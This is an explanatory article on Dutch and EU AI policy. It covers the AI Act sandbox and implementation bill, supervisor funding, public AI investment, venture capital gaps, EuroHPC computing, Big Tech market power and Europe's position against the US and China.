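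EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Act's room for perpetual experimentation makes its rules less stable. That would hurt small firms most, since they can least afford to keep revising their products. A sandbox can only interpret the law, but authorities in two countries may interpret it differently, and firms would then compete on less equal terms. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch cabinet paper on the proposal. As a Council recommendation, they would not be binding.

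### The Dutch sandbox and the 2026 bill

In January 2023 Adriaansens said the government and the supervisors were working out how best to set up a sandbox. In July 2025 the AP announced that the definitive sandbox would start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. In April 2026 the cabinet still described it as something the supervisors would set up. Other countries were slow too. In *Javni poziv za izbor vsebinskega področja regulativnega peskovnika za umetno inteligenco*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS invited proposals for the subject of its sandbox until 30 September 2026, which was after the act's original deadline.

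The cabinet wants ten supervisors to enforce the AI Act in the Netherlands. Companies would mostly deal with authorities they already know, such as the two financial supervisors for banks and insurers, or the health inspectorate for medical devices. The AP would cover most sensitive uses without an obvious supervisor, including hiring and education, as well as most banned practices and transparency duties. Two senior judicial officials would supervise AI in the courts, so the developer of Rajkowski's court tool would have to deal with them.

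A small firm could easily be unsure which of the ten supervisors to approach. The cabinet therefore plans a single sandbox for all sectors, with the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, as the central point of contact. The legal news site Conventus Law adds that the draft bill provides for one digital portal for applications and questions. The site puts the number of supervisors in the sandbox at eight, apparently leaving out the two judicial officials.

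Money is a more serious problem. Advising firms one by one takes experienced staff, whom the supervisors also need for inspections. In January 2023 Van Huffelen said the AP would receive 1 million euros that year for supervising algorithms, rising to 3.6 million in 2024, and that this was enough for now. Bouchallikh, of the green party GroenLinks, doubted this, citing research that the AP needed about twice its overall budget for its existing tasks. The AP's budget for 2027 is 56.8 million euros, 3.1 million (about 5 percent) less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). The cut comes as the authority prepares for its largest new task in years. The April letter left open whether supervisors would get extra money or have to move it from other work.

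The funding also affects the timetable, because the cabinet can send the implementation bill to the Tweede Kamer only once it has found all the money. Public consultation on the bill ran until 1 June 2026, according to Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026). The cabinet then has to revise the text and ask the Council of State, its legal adviser, for an opinion before submitting the bill to parliament, where both houses must approve it.

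Until the bill takes effect, the new supervisors have no formal powers under the AI Act, but companies must already obey the parts that apply. The EU's delay of the high-risk duties gives the Netherlands more time to prepare the help before small firms need it most. If the bill is not in force by December 2027, the firm in Zwolle will have to comply with the high-risk rules before any Dutch supervisor has the formal task of explaining them.

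## Investment and Europe's position against the United States and China

Adriaansens's AI policy combined common rules with public investment. In the committee debate of January 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's report, she said the government was investing 230 million euros in AI knowledge, innovation and talent in the Netherlands, which she called "really a lot of money". She said the European Commission was investing about 1 billion euros a year through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and cited an estimate of 20 billion a year for the EU as a whole. She said there was always the question of whether this was enough compared with America and China, but that it was a lot by European standards.

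### Which sums overlap

These three figures cannot simply be added together. The 20 billion covers the whole Union, so it presumably includes the Commission's billion and the Dutch money. The Commission had also set 20 billion a year as a target for public and private investment combined, so the estimate may partly reflect that target. Both European figures are annual, whereas the 230 million apparently covers programmes that run for several years.

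The largest of these programmes is AiNed, which is public-private and part of the National Growth Fund. The government set up the fund to finance projects that should raise long-term economic growth. AiNed aims to keep the Netherlands among the leading AI countries. It pays for research fellowships, among other things. In 2024 it was due to start "innovation labs" in which research institutions and technology companies develop products together, with a focus on small firms and start-ups.

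ROBUST, which began in early 2023, is a ten-year research programme on trustworthy and explainable AI. It creates PhD positions and laboratories that universities share with companies. The Dutch research council NWO contributes 25 million euros, and Adriaansens's ministry added 7.5 million.

Another figure, 204.5 million euros, often comes up in connection with the cabinet's January 2024 vision on generative AI. It is apparently the Growth Fund's contribution to AiNed. The letter presenting the vision, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), was signed by Adriaansens, Van Huffelen and education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf and lists AiNed under existing policy. The 204.5 million is therefore very probably part of the 230 million Adriaansens had cited a year earlier. Adding NWO's 25 million gives 229.5 million, which may be how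 she reached her figure, though she gave no breakdown.

Two other sums seem to be separate. The Growth Fund gave 80 million euros to NOLAI, a national laboratory for AI in primary and secondary schools, and the total for AiNed and NOLAI is more than 230 million. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, received 13.5 million in November 2023 from a scheme for applied research facilities. According to the vision, *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*, the cabinet had money for the actions it had decided on, but not for several it was only exploring.

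### Window dressing and the coordination centre

Adriaansens had cited the 230 million in reply to Van Weerdenburg of the PVV, who had called the cabinet's response to the WRR report "window dressing". Van Weerdenburg complained that the cabinet answered almost every recommendation by saying that it was on the agenda, that Brussels was dealing with it or that an action plan existed. She said that writing down what you intend to do is not the same as doing it. When Dekker-Abdulaziz pressed her, she accepted the new supervisor for algorithms as the one real result.

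Van Weerdenburg's best example was the 200 million euros a year for digital knowledge and skills, which the cabinet had presented as part of its answer to the WRR's call to demystify AI. She said this was the budget for teaching people to use a computer, now with an AI label on it. Adriaansens replied that people can only use AI once they know how a computer works, and left the rest to Van Huffelen, who called basic skills important but insufficient. Neither showed that the money was meant for AI in particular, so Van Weerdenburg's charge holds up well here. It is much weaker against AiNed and ROBUST, which do fund AI research.

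Van Weerdenburg also wanted the AI coordination centre that the WRR had recommended. She compared the existing arrangements to a patchwork and asked for one independent place where anyone in society could go. Adriaansens replied that existing bodies were already coordinating, much as she would reply to Van Weerdenburg's motion two months later. She pointed to a new committee of senior officials from the ministries and a new directorate at the data protection authority. She warned against confusing the means with the end. She said that putting coordination outside the government would move the responsibility elsewhere, and that the cabinet had chosen to bear it itself.

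Van Weerdenburg objected that parliament would then have to rely on ministers' own reports. Adriaansens asked to produce those reports first, after which members could judge their reliability and the progress made. The two did not settle the matter.

Adriaansens had a point about responsibility, since an outside centre cannot give orders to a ministry. But she conceded that the cabinet's plans and the WRR's report had developed side by side, perhaps without enough connection, a problem that a coordination centre is supposed to prevent.

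### Start-ups and venture capital

In April 2024 VVD members asked how many Dutch start-ups were active in AI and how this compared with other member states. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer in May, Adriaansens said that 87 of the country's 800 AI start-ups had come out of scientific research and were developing innovative applications themselves. She gave no start-up numbers for other countries, but she did compare venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership.

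Between 2019 and 2023, investors put 2.2 billion euros of venture capital into Dutch companies that apply AI. This was 15 percent of all investment in Dutch start-ups and scale-ups. The European share was also 15 percent, on a total of 50.2 billion euros. In the United States, 22 percent of start-up investment went to AI.

The letter labels the European total "EU en VS" ("EU and US"). This must be a mistake, because the next sentence contrasts the European share with the American one. The writer probably meant "VK", the United Kingdom. In that case the total for the EU alone was well below 50.2 billion, since Britain has one of Europe's largest venture capital markets.

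If the 2.2 billion euros that AI companies raised over five years was 15 percent of all Dutch start-up funding, the total was about 14.7 billion. With a 22 percent share, AI companies would have raised about 3.2 billion, or 1 billion more. A government and a few pension funds could probably arrange the extra 200 million a year.

However, the percentages do not reflect the difference in market size. By the same calculation, European start-ups raised a total of about 335 billion euros. If American start-ups raised three times as much, a multiple chosen only for illustration, their AI companies would have received about 221 billion, more than four times what European AI companies received. Raising AI's share of European investment to 22 percent would add only 23 billion, and that money would come from other European start-ups unless the total market grew.

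The figures also give little information about who is developing advanced AI, because "companies that apply AI" is a broad category that can include both a web shop with a good recommendation system and a developer of language models.

Adriaansens described several public instruments to increase the supply of capital. Her ministry was evaluating its own venture capital schemes. The European Innovation Council, part of Horizon Europe, offers subsidies that it can combine with an investment in the company. It selects proposals on excellence and expected impact and does not allocate money by country.

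D66 members asked whether these instruments could compete with investment in other markets. Adriaansens answered that they made European start-ups less dependent on foreign capital and computing power, but that she expected them to narrow the venture capital gap only to a limited extent. She said Europe also needed better access to computing power, more private venture capital and a stronger industrial policy. Sixteen months earlier, in January 2023, she had left open whether Europe was investing enough.

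### Why scale matters

The cabinet explained in *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* why generative AI favours those with the most money. Developers can improve a model simply by using more chips and data, and half a system has much less than half the value of a whole one. The best models attract the most users and investors, which helps their developers stay ahead. The cabinet considered it almost impossible for Dutch organisations to win a place in this market. A few companies elsewhere in the EU were training new models, but they trailed large American and Chinese competitors. Europe could offer the necessary scale only if its countries worked together.

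According to the vision, the computing power used to train these models grows by a factor of four a year. At that rate, training runs would become 64 times as large in the three years it might take to plan and build a supercomputer. The algorithms also become 2.5 times as efficient each year, so developers who follow would need only about a sixteenth of the original computing power to match a model from three years earlier. A public supercomputer can therefore help researchers and start-ups work with fairly recent techniques, but it is unlikely to put them in the lead.

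The Netherlands is stronger in chip production. The American company NVIDIA designs more than three quarters of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using lithography machines that come almost entirely from the Netherlands. In May 2024 Adriaansens wrote that Dutch industry was strong in building such machines but weaker in designing AI chips. Several Dutch start-ups were designing chips that run AI inside devices such as security cameras and sensors. This is a more realistic market for a small company than data centre chips, which NVIDIA dominates.

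### Computing time from EuroHPC

For start-ups that need a lot of computing power, Adriaansens pointed to EuroHPC, the joint European undertaking that funds supercomputers. In January 2024, the Commission had proposed that EuroHPC also set up "AI factories", which combine computers suited to AI with support for developers. Adriaansens explained that the 2.1 billion euros mentioned in the proposal was EuroHPC's existing budget. About 400 million of it would go to the AI factories instead of a future general supercomputer, because the technology for that machine was not ready and demand for AI computing was very high.

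A start-up that wants computing time waits for a call for proposals and applies through the Commission's funding portal. Independent international experts assess and rank the applications, and EuroHPC's governing board approves the list. Successful applicants pay nothing, or much less than a commercial provider would charge. Afterwards they must report on their results and energy use.

Price is the main attraction, since European companies remain free to use computers elsewhere. But a start-up may need computing time for its product before a call for applications opens. Adriaansens acknowledged that the proposal would not reduce bureaucracy. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) helps companies of any size with their applications. Since 2023 the government has also offered to co-finance Dutch participants in EuroHPC projects, and by May 2024 it had committed almost 2.5 million euros.

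NSC members asked for examples of Dutch research institutions and start-ups that had already used EuroHPC successfully. Adriaansens named four universities and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, but no start-ups. The programme had so far helped researchers more than the companies she now wanted to support.

### The Dutch AI facility

Several parties asked whether the Netherlands could build up its own AI sector without its own AI supercomputer. SURF had run the national supercomputer, Snellius, since 2021, mainly for ordinary scientific work. Adriaansens answered that it could, because Dutch users could apply for European computing time and the government could buy a share in machines abroad. The government had already invested in Jules Verne, a very large supercomputer planned in France. Half of its computing time would go to users across Europe, and France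 and the Netherlands would split the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Still, she expected a Dutch computer to help with data and talent. The cabinet was exploring a national AI facility with computing capacity and expertise for large models. The January 2024 vision scheduled this work for 2024 and 2025, but set aside no money to build the facility and left the decision to the next cabinet. For EuroHPC to pay half the cost of such a computer, a Dutch consortium would have to provide the other half.

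The plan went ahead after Adriaansens left office. In 2025 a later cabinet promised 70 million euros for an AI factory in Groningen, and the region promised another 60 million. EuroHPC selected the project that October, with a European contribution of about 70 million. The factory combines a supercomputer with a centre of expertise, much like the facility Adriaansens's cabinet had been exploring. She had described demand as very high in 2024, and the organisers planned to have the computer running in 2027.

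Computers also need fast connections. Adriaansens wrote in May 2024 that five of the nine active sea cables landing in the Netherlands were at least 25 years old and would probably go out of use in the coming years. Denmark, Ireland, France and Spain had encouraged new transatlantic cables. Companies in the sector said Dutch restrictions on new data centres were damaging the country's reputation as a landing place for cables. National and local policy was holding back infrastructure that AI needs, and Adriaansens offered only a public-private coalition to attract new cables.

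### Big Tech's market power

Start-ups that cannot find enough European capital may turn to the large American technology companies. GroenLinks-PvdA, a green and social democratic alliance, asked about such investments after Microsoft made a deal with the French developer Mistral. Adriaansens replied that such investments could drive innovation and that AI companies were competing hard. But she shared the concern that a few established companies, often those strong in cloud computing, were becoming more and more important.

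She did not object to their lead in data, computing power and development capacity in itself. She wanted to prevent a company from using its power in one market to dominate AI, for example by building AI into services that customers already use. This would damage the level playing field and could eventually leave consumers with less choice. In their January 2024 letter to the Tweede Kamer, she and her co-signatories had also mentioned higher prices and unfair trading practices.

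Adriaansens thought it important that regulators could deal with takeovers meant to weaken innovation or remove a future competitor. In her view, ordinary competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest platforms, already gave them tools to do so. Yet the cabinet had said in the January vision that it was pressing for the act to cover AI applications, so it evidently saw some need to extend or clarify it.

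Because competition law can stop a company from abusing its position but does not provide rivals with chips, the government was also subsidising new European cloud services, with 71 million euros of Dutch money for projects running until 2028. The two aims can conflict. If regulators make it harder for Microsoft or Google to invest in a European start-up, the capital has to come from elsewhere, and Adriaansens expected public instruments to fill only a small part of the gap.

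### Open strategic autonomy and the talks between three large countries

NSC members asked whether it was undesirable to leave more and more AI, software and cloud services to companies outside the EU. Adriaansens did not directly say yes, but cited the policy of open strategic autonomy, which means being "open where possible, protective where necessary". She wrote that an open economy had helped make the Netherlands prosperous and that nobody could remove every risk and dependency. She said the government should address those that most threaten national security, the country's earning capacity and society, and then choose what to do within the Netherlands and the EU and what to do with partner countries.

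This gives the government a way to rank dependencies, but she did not say how high AI ranks. The January letter was more specific. The signatories wrote that the Netherlands depended largely on language models from outside Europe, and that this could become a risk if those models did not fit European norms and values. One of their answers was GPT-NL, which SURF is developing with TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Its budget is far too small for it to compete with the leading models, but it could be useful to public bodies that want a Dutch model and need to know what data went into it.

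Adriaansens wanted most of the work to happen at European level, which made the talks between France, Germany and Italy on industrial cooperation in strategic sectors, including AI, awkward. GroenLinks-PvdA asked why the Netherlands was not taking part and what it might be missing. Adriaansens replied that European countries needed to cooperate to reach a competitive scale, and that the Commission's plans matched the aims of the three countries. She did not say whether the Netherlands had tried to join.

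Adriaansens did show that the Netherlands was not isolated, since it was working with France and Italy, among others, on a shared European infrastructure for language technology. In January the cabinet had still been considering whether to join. But Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU economies, can agree on priorities among themselves before the other 24 members have a say. In November 2023 these three governments had opposed binding rules for the models underlying generative AI, while the Netherlands was working for European supervision of them.

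### The investment gap since 2024

Planned AI investment on both sides of the Atlantic has grown greatly since Adriaansens left office. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to 500 billion dollars in American data centres over four years. The Commission followed in February with InvestAI, which is meant to raise 200 billion euros, including 20 billion for a few very large computing centres. These are announced amounts rather than money spent, and most of the European total has to come from private investors.

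Microsoft alone planned to spend about 80 billion dollars on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, roughly four times the annual amount Adriaansens had cited for the entire EU. American companies were spending still more in 2026. Europe has increased its investment, but the gap has widened since she questioned whether 20 billion was enough.

Money is not the only factor in AI competitiveness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, although US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. European developers could take some encouragement from this, but DeepSeek had a wealthy hedge fund behind it and thousands of its own chips. Most of the 800 Dutch start-ups are unlikely to get that level of resources through a EuroHPC call.
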